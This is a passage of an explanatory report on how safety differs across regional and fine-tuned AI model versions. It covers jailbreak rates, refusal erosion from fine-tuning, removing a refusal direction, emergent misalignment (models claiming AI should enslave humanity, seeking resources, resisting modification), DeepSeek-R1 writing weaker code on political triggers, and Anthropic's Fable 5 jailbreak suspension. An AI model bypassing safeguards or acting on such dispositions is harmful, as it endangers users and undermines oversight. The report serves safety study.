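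Individual updates were less dependable. OpenAI's models did not improve after GPT-5, and its cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 most common types of weakness. Google's models became much better at writing both working code and secure code, but the gap between the two hardly changed and was still 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost every model, old or new, also failed to clean up text before writing it into a log or a web header, so updating would not protect a region from those two flaws.

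An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, which Santos de Moura and colleagues set out to extend, found that the gap did not narrow significantly across four versions of Llama. An EU company that stayed on an older Llama because of the licence may therefore have lost little code security by not moving to Llama 4. It would probably have gained more by switching to another developer's model.

### Whether a less capable model does less harm

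An older model may be easier to trick but less useful to the person who tricks it. If two versions face the same number of attacks, the expected harm from each is roughly proportional to the attack success rate multiplied by the harm a successful attack can do. In Mitra's test, attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 would still be less harmful if each successful attack on it did less than about 36% (12.3/33.7) as much harm as one on Gemma 4.

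A weaker model plausibly gives an attacker less help with tasks that require expert knowledge, because it starts with less ability and loses more of it when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected models' scores on five benchmarks. A jailbroken model typically scored about as well as an unattacked model one or two levels of capability below it, but stronger models lost less. Claude Opus 4.6, when given time to reason, lost almost nothing on four of the five benchmarks under nearly all the jailbreaks.

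*JailMeter* adds that smaller models sometimes resist complicated attacks because they cannot follow them. Pal found the opposite pattern overall. Harmful requests inside published jailbreaks succeeded 71% of the time against a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 51% against one with 7 billion and 13% against one with 72 billion. The smallest model gave confused replies 31% of the time, but even if all of those had been wrongly counted as successes, its rate would still be about 40%. Pal ran the smaller models in compressed form on a local machine and used the largest through a hosted service, which may account for some of the difference.

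The argument that less capable models are safer is much weaker for everyday harms. A fraudster does not need a leading model to write a convincing email, and bad advice to a suicidal teenager can be just as dangerous from an old model. Going back to an earlier version also does not always remove a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that older models could reproduce the behaviour reported for Fable 5.

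A determined attacker can also get around a regional restriction, as some ordinary users do. Limiting a region to a weaker model therefore does little to stop attackers, while the region's ordinary users still depend on that model's safeguards. An old model's lower capability makes expert-level misuse less of a concern, but it doesn't justify leaving the model's known weaknesses unrepaired.

### Removing image input

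Some regional versions are current models with a feature missing. If a company removes image input, nobody can attack the model with an image, but the same request may still work as text. Ford and colleagues' test helps separate these effects because every image prompt had a text-only equivalent.

If *m* is the success rate with images and *t* the rate with text, the share of attack ideas that work only with an image is between *m* − *t* (or zero, if that is negative) and *m*. Removing image input would stop only these attacks, assuming that attackers try the text version instead.

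For GPT-4o, the share is between zero and 9%. Removing images would have closed its less vulnerable route but left the text route, with its 30% success rate, open. For Qwen VL Plus, the share is between 16% and 47%, so removing images would have brought a real benefit. For GPT-5, the share is between 1% and 27%, a range too wide to show whether removal would have made much difference. The paper does not report how many ideas worked in only one form, which would narrow these ranges.

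A careless comparison could make a stripped-down model look less safe than the full one. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 19% of all the prompts but to 30% of the text-only ones. A regulator that tested a text-only version on text prompts and compared the result with the full model's overall 19% would conclude that removing images had made the model less safe, even though its behaviour on text was identical.

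Removing image input from the interface also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the changes this required may have disturbed its safety training for text. If so, a regional version of Gemma 3 with image input hidden would still have the weakness. A separate text model, like the one Meta offered Europe in 2024, might avoid it. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and Gemma 4 also accepts images but is the most resistant of the four.

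### No direct test of a regional version

No published study has compared attack success rates between a regional version and its lead version. All the evidence above comes from comparing versions that differ in age, size or features, and a regional version may differ from its lead version in several of these ways at once.

Pal came closest, by sending the same jailbreaks to four models through internet connections in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin. Location made no detectable difference for the three models that Pal could test from every city, but the experiment would probably have missed a change of less than five to eight percentage points in a single city. Pal also reached those three models through an intermediary service, which may have hidden the user's city from the company running each model.

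Pal contacted only Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. Its success rates were 9.4% from Tokyo, 10.1% from Mumbai and 8.8% from San Francisco. There is no figure for Berlin because Google did not offer the free service there.

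## Models retrained or replaced to satisfy one country

Pal varied the city that requests came from, and the companies probably ran the same weights for every city. Some companies change the model itself for one country, by fine-tuning the lead version, training a separate model or using one from a local developer. Governments usually want these changes for linguistic, legal or political reasons, but the changes can also affect how the model handles requests unrelated to the country.

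### OpenAI's versions for the UAE and Estonia

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the AI company G42 on a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the government of the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the project expected the chatbot to speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and perhaps to restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

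The UAE would have two regional versions of ChatGPT. Officials would use one with altered weights, while the public would keep the global version, which OpenAI planned to adapt only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. According to Albergotti, OpenAI considers full retraining too expensive for a local version, so it adds new layers to the finished model through post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes fine-tuning.

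OpenAI published its localisation policy on the same day as Albergotti's article. For every deployment, including those for governments, OpenAI promises not to let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and not to let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. For products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also promises to leave the balance of facts unchanged, provide easy access to safety-critical information, and tell users about legally required omissions and anything a local version adds.

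The policy does not make clear whether a chatbot for government employees counts as a consumer product. If it doesn't, the rule about the balance of facts may not cover the one version whose customer reportedly wants it to follow a political line.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi with the emirate's government, its oil company, its sovereign investor and a subsidiary of G42. The government's project converts regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a pilot was already running on food imports. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency account published by Gulf News, adds that the computing takes place in data centres inside the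 UAE. Neither article mentions a ChatGPT tuned to Emirati dialect or politics, so the deals are not evidence that OpenAI has delivered one. Running a model in local data centres also does not by itself change what the model refuses.

Estonia's student pilot is further along. A team that included the education ministry and university researchers tailored an app based on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu, and it has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. By May 2026, about half of Estonia's 20,000 upper secondary students were using it, the education minister told Politico in an interview summarised by Fintech Baltic.

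The Estonian app shows that localisation can add protections. According to Apolitical, Estonia insisted on two conditions: nobody may use students' conversations to train the underlying model, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. A global chatbot might give a distressed teenager in Estonia a general answer or the number of a foreign helpline.

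Students benefit only if they use the app. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an education report that OpenAI published in November, reports an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 for the app, from 182 respondents. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning the share of respondents who would discourage others from using it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share who were enthusiastic about it. A student who goes back to an ordinary chatbot loses the link to Estonian services.

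OpenAI's report also advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has already analysed the programme's risks. According to the *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, published by TI-Hüpe, the foundation that runs the programme, the analysis covers teaching, school culture and data use as well as the technology. That is much broader than testing whether the app refuses as many dangerous requests as ordinary ChatGPT.

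### Apple's models in China

Apple trained its own large language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help, according to a Reuters report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba*. Apple became the first foreign company with the Chinese government's approval to offer a proprietary AI model there. Its product for mainland China also includes Alibaba's Qwen and uses Baidu's technology for search, according to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*.

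China requires companies to register generative models before offering them to the public. Its internet regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, about 22 months after Apple Intelligence first launched elsewhere. In November, the first test version of iOS 27.3 brought the features to Chinese iPhones. The regulator's Shanghai office announced on 9 November that Apple had registered to extend them to tablets, and a week later test versions brought them to the iPad and the Mac.

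Accounts differ on how much Qwen does. MacRumors compares it to the ChatGPT extension that Apple offers in other countries, which answers some requests in place of Apple's own models. The Next Web describes Alibaba's model as the brain of the whole product. This matters for safety because the safeguards applied to a request depend on which model receives it. If Apple's model refuses to help with a scam but Qwen does not, an attacker who can choose between them can still get help from Qwen.

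Repairs are also more complicated. Apple can correct its own Chinese model, but it may have to wait for Alibaba to fix a flaw in Qwen and for Baidu to fix one in the search results. A fix that Apple makes to its US models may not work for any of the three.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on medical notes or local laws rewards good answers about medicine or law. The training data usually includes few refusals, so the model's tendency to refuse can weaken as its weights change.

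Researchers have found that a model's refusals depend heavily on a small part of its internal activity. To find this part, they compare the activity on harmful and harmless requests and compute a direction **r** that separates the two. If **h** is the model's activity at some point and **r** has length one, then **h** − (**h**·**r**)**r** is the same activity with that direction removed. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) removed the direction from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model refused all four harmful test requests before the removal and none afterwards.

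If refusals depend on such a narrow structure, training on an unrelated subject could accidentally damage them. But researchers disagree about how separate that structure is. Seth and colleagues cite work that found no clean way to separate updates that affect safety from those that affect ability.

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift, meaning a change in a model's safety behaviour after an update or fine-tuning. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four small open-weight models on ordinary material from up to five fields. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, an addition of rank 16 contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the table's 16.8 million.

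They then measured how often each model refused on seven sets of harmful requests and averaged the seven rates. The table gives the change in percentage points. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
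| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than their originals, and one did not change. The median drop was about 25 percentage points. Training on code cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely affected Qwen3, so a developer can't use the subject of the training material alone to predict how far refusals will fall.

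The columns for general instructions and law are probably the most relevant to a national version. A government that wants a chatbot to use its dialect and answer questions about its institutions and laws would supply broad material of that kind. In this experiment, every model lost at least 26 points after training on general instructions.

These figures do not predict how a product such as ChatGPT would behave, because the models are small, each result comes from a single run, and the fine-tuning included no special effort to preserve refusals. OpenAI could mix safety examples into its local training or repair the model afterwards. Seth and colleagues substantially increased refusals with several repair methods.

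A single test can also miss the drift. After medical training, the larger Llama still refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set but only 22.1% in another. A developer that checked only the first set would have concluded that little had changed.

The same problem appears in a case study that resembles adaptation to local law. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending it fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model was already bad at this task, and fine-tuning made it worse. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have included only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two prompts to none.

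### Emergent misalignment

Retraining can do more complex damage than removing refusals. Researchers have found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. Nothing else in the training was harmful, yet the model asserted in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave humanity.

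When the researchers said the same code was for educational use, the training had little effect. The model apparently learned from the context as well as the code. One interpretation is that writing flawed code fits a generally malicious character when the user is unsuspecting, but not when the code is for a security class. Kaplan favours another interpretation, that the training erodes the model's existing safety behaviour more than it teaches anything new.

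Emergent misalignment is often rare. In a later experiment that Kaplan cites, Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. The subject of the training also matters, since insecure code hardly affected some Qwen models that became misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

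Kaplan studied how much harmful material it takes to cause a measurable change. He fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He then tested whether the models sought extra resources for themselves, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. The first two tests each had 30 questions in six wordings, and the third had 35 requests from a standard collection.

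Kaplan compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure noise. The samples showed no difference, as expected, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and had a far larger effect than correct advice. The changes were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed them.

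Llama's behaviour worsened as the harmful share grew, but Qwen3.5, which can reason step by step before it answers, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same weights produced steadily worse answers as the share increased. Measurements of the model's internal activity had shown the drift even before its behaviour changed.

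Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning, roughly a few paragraphs, hid most of the drift. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not planning harm and then concealing it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the drift, although Kaplan is less certain of this estimate.

A regional version could expose such hidden drift if an operator shortened or disabled reasoning to save money. Tests run with full reasoning would then be a poor guide to how the deployed version behaves. Kaplan's experiment does not show how likely this is in practice, because few developers would knowingly train a national chatbot on harmful medical advice. The main evidence on whether training a model to follow a political line can have a similar effect comes from a Chinese model.

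### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the weights directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so any effect had to come from the model itself.

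The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user that were irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, and another AI model scored the security of the code.

Without any such description, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. That is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, a relative increase of about 43% (8.2/19). CrowdStrike's headline finding that political subjects increase the risk of severe flaws by "up to 50%" also refers to a relative increase, not to percentage points.

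The figure for Tibet is also less precise than the total number of prompts suggests. Fifty tasks repeated five times give 250 answers for each description, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, chance alone would make about six differences look significant at the usual 5% level. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. Its broader finding is more persuasive than the Tibet result alone, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

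The AI judge is another possible source of error. In a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human annotator 91% of the time on whether a program was vulnerable. Its mistakes would mostly cancel out in a comparison between prompts, unless it judged a program more harshly because the code mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs.

CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have caused the effect. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to avoid or oppose certain subjects. R1 could then have learned to associate those subjects with something bad and, as in emergent misalignment, behaved worse whenever they came up. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

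The experiment could not isolate the effect of political training. To do that, researchers would need to give the same coding tasks to two copies of the same base model, one with the political training and one without. One other possible explanation is that the text R1 learned from mentions Tibet or the Uyghurs more often in connection with hacking or amateur software. CrowdStrike also included prompts about the Islamic State, which could help separate a reaction to Chinese politics from a reaction to anything with unpleasant associations, but it does not report those results separately.

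R1's refusals are better evidence that its training included political restrictions. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 first reasoned that the group was sensitive, then drew up a detailed plan for the program, then refused in a single sentence. No outside filter was present, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights. They don't show that the same training made R1's code less secure.

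The effect also appeared in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. This model's biases were often stronger than R1's. A company outside China could therefore introduce the same weakness into its own model by training it on R1's answers, even if it started from an American model.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure AI code. Its result shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but an independent replication would be useful. Anyone can download R1, and CrowdStrike published its prompt template and most of its user descriptions, but not the full set of programming tasks.

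People everywhere download the same R1 weights, so R1 is not a regional version in the strict sense. A programmer in Canada who uses it gets whatever effects its Chinese political training had. A separate version for China could have kept those effects inside the country, though people there would still have been subject to them.

### Retraining compared with replacement

Fine-tuning and replacement create different safety problems. A developer that fine-tunes its lead version for one country starts with safeguards it has already tested, but the fine-tuning may weaken them. The developer can measure the damage by giving both versions the same requests. If the local version's refusal rate is 30 percentage points lower, the developer knows that the local training caused the drop and can try again.

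A replacement model can't be compared with the original in that way, because it never had the original's safeguards. Doubao, which Tesla put into its cars in China instead of Grok, has safeguards that ByteDance trained and tested, probably with a different idea of what counts as dangerous. Chinese rules put great weight on political content, for instance, and a model can be very strict about that but lax about malware.

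A replacement model can also be safer. Timm and colleagues found Grok 4.5 far easier to jailbreak than the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the choice of developer can matter far more than moderate fine-tuning. They did not test Doubao, but if it resists attacks better than Grok, Chinese Tesla drivers gained from the change.

Where a law only requires a company to withhold certain content, a filter outside the model is usually less risky than retraining or replacing the model, because it doesn't change the model's own refusals. Filters are less suitable for teaching a model a dialect or a school curriculum, and users can sometimes get round them. They also leave the restricted knowledge in the model, as some political training seems to do. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes an experiment by the research lab Gazzetta in which DeepSeek's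 chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed it more aggressively.

### OpenAI's case for national versions and its critics

OpenAI argues that few countries can develop their own leading model, so most need a way to adapt someone else's. Governments have told the company that they want more than a translated product. Since May 2025, OpenAI has offered partner countries a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, in coordination with the US government. It has also argued that democracies should export AI rather than leave the market to China.

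Critics object that the customer is a government, whose interests may conflict with those of its citizens. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, sees value in AI that serves people in their own languages, but she thinks partnerships with states raise serious questions about protecting human rights from government demands. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told the same publication, "You can't conflate governments and humans". In her view, a company that serves a government that denies free expression helps that government consolidate control.

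The Preamble also complained that OpenAI had set no boundaries on localisation. The policy of February 2026 partly answers that objection, because it forbids some uses and promises to tell ChatGPT's users about omissions. It doesn't specify who will check whether OpenAI complies. The Just Security article, whose writers also wrote Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, recommends that companies investigate the human rights effects of localisation projects and consult local civil society organisations.

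Refusing to make national versions would not keep political restrictions out of AI models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models to write material critical of governments and leaders. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government, such as China's or Saudi Arabia's, than when it was a permissive one, such as Japan's or Chile's. The Board's own report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, names the developers as Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and leaves open whether they intended this. Each group had only five countries, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. But if the pattern is real, global models already apply some local speech restrictions to everyone, with no notice to users.

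The debate and OpenAI's policy have both mostly been about censorship. The policy limits deliberate changes to the model, not the unintended ones studied in the fine-tuning experiments. A ChatGPT for Emirati officials could follow every rule on political balance and still refuse fewer requests for malware than the global version. The policy does not commit OpenAI to testing for this or to publishing the results.

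## How a safety fix reaches every version

If training for one country weakens a model's refusals, or a new jailbreak works on all versions, somebody has to notice the problem, tell the developer, and get a fix into every copy that people use. Different people control these steps, and the process can fail at any step.

| Step | Who controls it | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, users, attackers, the developer's testers | Nobody tests the regional version, or the finder keeps the flaw secret |
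| Report | The finder | The developer never gets the prompts it needs to reproduce the attack |
| Repair | The developer of the model or classifier | The flaw is in another company's model, or the developer no longer supports the version |
| Testing | The developer, sometimes a government | The fix blocks too many legitimate requests |
| Release on the developer's own services | The developer | A government forbids it |
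| Cloud platforms | The cloud company and its customers' administrators | The platform updates late, or a customer leaves the model switched off |
| Devices and apps | The device maker, the app's developer, the user | Nobody installs the update |
| Downloaded copies | Whoever runs the copy | The operator never hears of the fix, or removes it |

An ordinary software flaw shows the difference between the last two rows. Google's Agent Studio, which writes web applications, had been putting code in them that let attackers misdirect the server's requests. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), anyone who had generated or downloaded an app before 1 July had to regenerate it and deploy the new version. Google announced this on 20 July. It could correct Agent Studio but not the apps already on other people's servers. Another Google tool, CodeMender, automatically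 checks for updates up to once a day, so its users don't need to read the release notes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

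Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export control order on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

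The shutdown took only hours. Anthropic announced it on its status page about three and a half hours after the order, according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day.

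Information about the flaw was harder to get. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it was not certain. A developer that doesn't know which flaw prompted an order can't be sure it is fixing the right one.

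The government has made only some of its reasons public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. It also cited a Politico story that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) described a broader concern about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries.

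Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. In Anthropic's view, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

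If those tests are right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to another available model. But officials may have worried more about the safeguards than about the particular vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public. A method that bypasses them for a routine task might lead to one that works for a dangerous task. Anthropic, however, pointed to thousands of hours of testing in which the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had found no universal jailbreak.

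Nationality was a poor criterion for either concern, since an American could have used the bypass just as easily. The order also shows that restricting some users can mean restricting everyone when a developer can't tell them apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a similar order could leave Americans with one version and everyone else with another.

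### A new classifier and more false alarms

Anthropic trained an improved safeguard classifier for Fable 5 without changing the model's weights. The classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found both extraordinarily strong.

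The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not predict how the classifier will perform against attacks that nobody has yet reported. The retrained classifier in Piet and colleagues' experiment, for example, missed most attacks of a kind absent from its data.

The fix also made the model less convenient. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past a classifier reaches only harmless material. It calls this extra zone a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic believes the reported jailbreaks got no further than this margin. Blocking the Amazon technique therefore meant blocking more ordinary coding and debugging.

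Anthropic did not publish the increase in false alarms, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the others. It would then block about 50 more legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

What happens to those 50 requests depends on the platform. Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Developers who reach Fable 5 through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects apps to many models, can instead choose their own list of substitutes (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). With the same classifier, one user can therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, another an answer from Sonnet 5, and a third a refusal.

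### How access returned

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan, Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

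Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to do the same on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. AWS restored it at about the same time. A tester at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got an answer from it through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, at 3:50 pm Japanese time on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in San Francisco. Vercel and DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) also announced its return on 1 July. GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot that day, according to a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduced.

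Google Cloud was probably slower. In a forum post about Claude Sonnet 5, which it launched on 30 June, Google Cloud told customers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Its release notes record Fable 5's original launch but not its return, so the exact delay is unclear. The date for Microsoft Foundry is also unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the rollout to all three clouds as still under way.

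Even on AWS, the model worked through only some routes. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it listed as active in five regions, three in the United States and one each in Ireland and Japan. The list did not include Stockholm, one of the two regions where Channy (2026) had announced the model in June. Requests through the American route succeeded, but those through a global route failed, and another Bedrock interface didn't recognise the model. A customer in Tokyo could therefore have seen the model listed but been unable to use it.

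Companies that use Copilot also had a say, because Fable 5 is off by default and an administrator must enable it and accept that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Anthropic needs this record because some misuse is visible only across many requests. When its successor, Fable 5.1, reached Copilot on 1 September, GitHub offered some eligible enterprise customers access without data retention. This gives those customers more privacy but probably makes it harder for Anthropic to spot an attack spread over several days. AWS (2026) added Fable 5.1 on the same date to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government and regulated customers, so a separate cloud does not always mean a long wait.

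### Anthropic's proposed jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
- *Breadth*: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
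- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn it into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily others can obtain it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. Its other two scores are less obvious, though it might rate quite high for ease, because asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify suspending a model, so two people could agree on all four scores and still disagree about the order of 12 June.

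For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels and a programme for researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks. It has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing, but has made no similar promise to other governments whose citizens use the model.

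A single score could mislead when several versions are in use. A jailbreak that needs dozens of attempts on the lead version may work on the first try on a fine-tuned version with weaker refusals. Discoverability also changes over time. Once the developer fixes the lead version, researchers may publish the technique, making it easier to find while other versions still lack the fix.

### Why a classifier spreads faster than new weights

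Zheng told Vercel's customers that the Fable 5 that was restored to them in July was the same model they had used in June, with updated classifiers. They could keep using the same model name, and nobody had to repeat any fine-tuning.

A classifier works outside the model, so the same one can protect many versions. Suppose a developer has a lead version and nine national fine-tunes. If it corrects the lead version's weights, the fine-tunes keep the flaw, because each has its own weights, made from the earlier model. The developer has to train or patch all nine, then check each for side effects on everything the model does. If it corrects a shared classifier, it makes one change and mainly needs to check which requests the classifier now blocks. If the new classifier is faulty, the developer can easily restore the previous one without changing the model.

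The speed of Fable 5's return is only weak evidence for this advantage, because Anthropic had 18 days to prepare and every platform was waiting to switch the model back on. The suspension also prevented any fix lag, since nobody could use the model until it was fixed.

A shared classifier also protects only the requests that pass through it, and downloaded copies can run without one. Platforms may add their own protections, such as Microsoft's optional guardrails in Foundry. Copies that the developer doesn't host, and fine-tuned versions that refuse less reliably, need a fix that changes what happens inside the model. Researchers have proposed several safety patches small enough to distribute separately.

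### A learned prefix

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that adds a short run of artificial embeddings before those of the user's prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The added embeddings work somewhat like a hidden instruction, but training sets their numbers directly, so they need not correspond to real words.

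If the prefix has ℓ artificial tokens and each embedding has *d* numbers, the patch **P** is a table of ℓ × *d* numbers. The researchers used 50 tokens. For the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, *d* is 4,096, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 400 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

The aim is to make the old model, M, behave like a safer one, M′. Ideally, training would choose **P** to minimise the average of

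KL( π<sub>M′</sub>(· | x) ‖ π<sub>M</sub>(· | [**P**; x]) )

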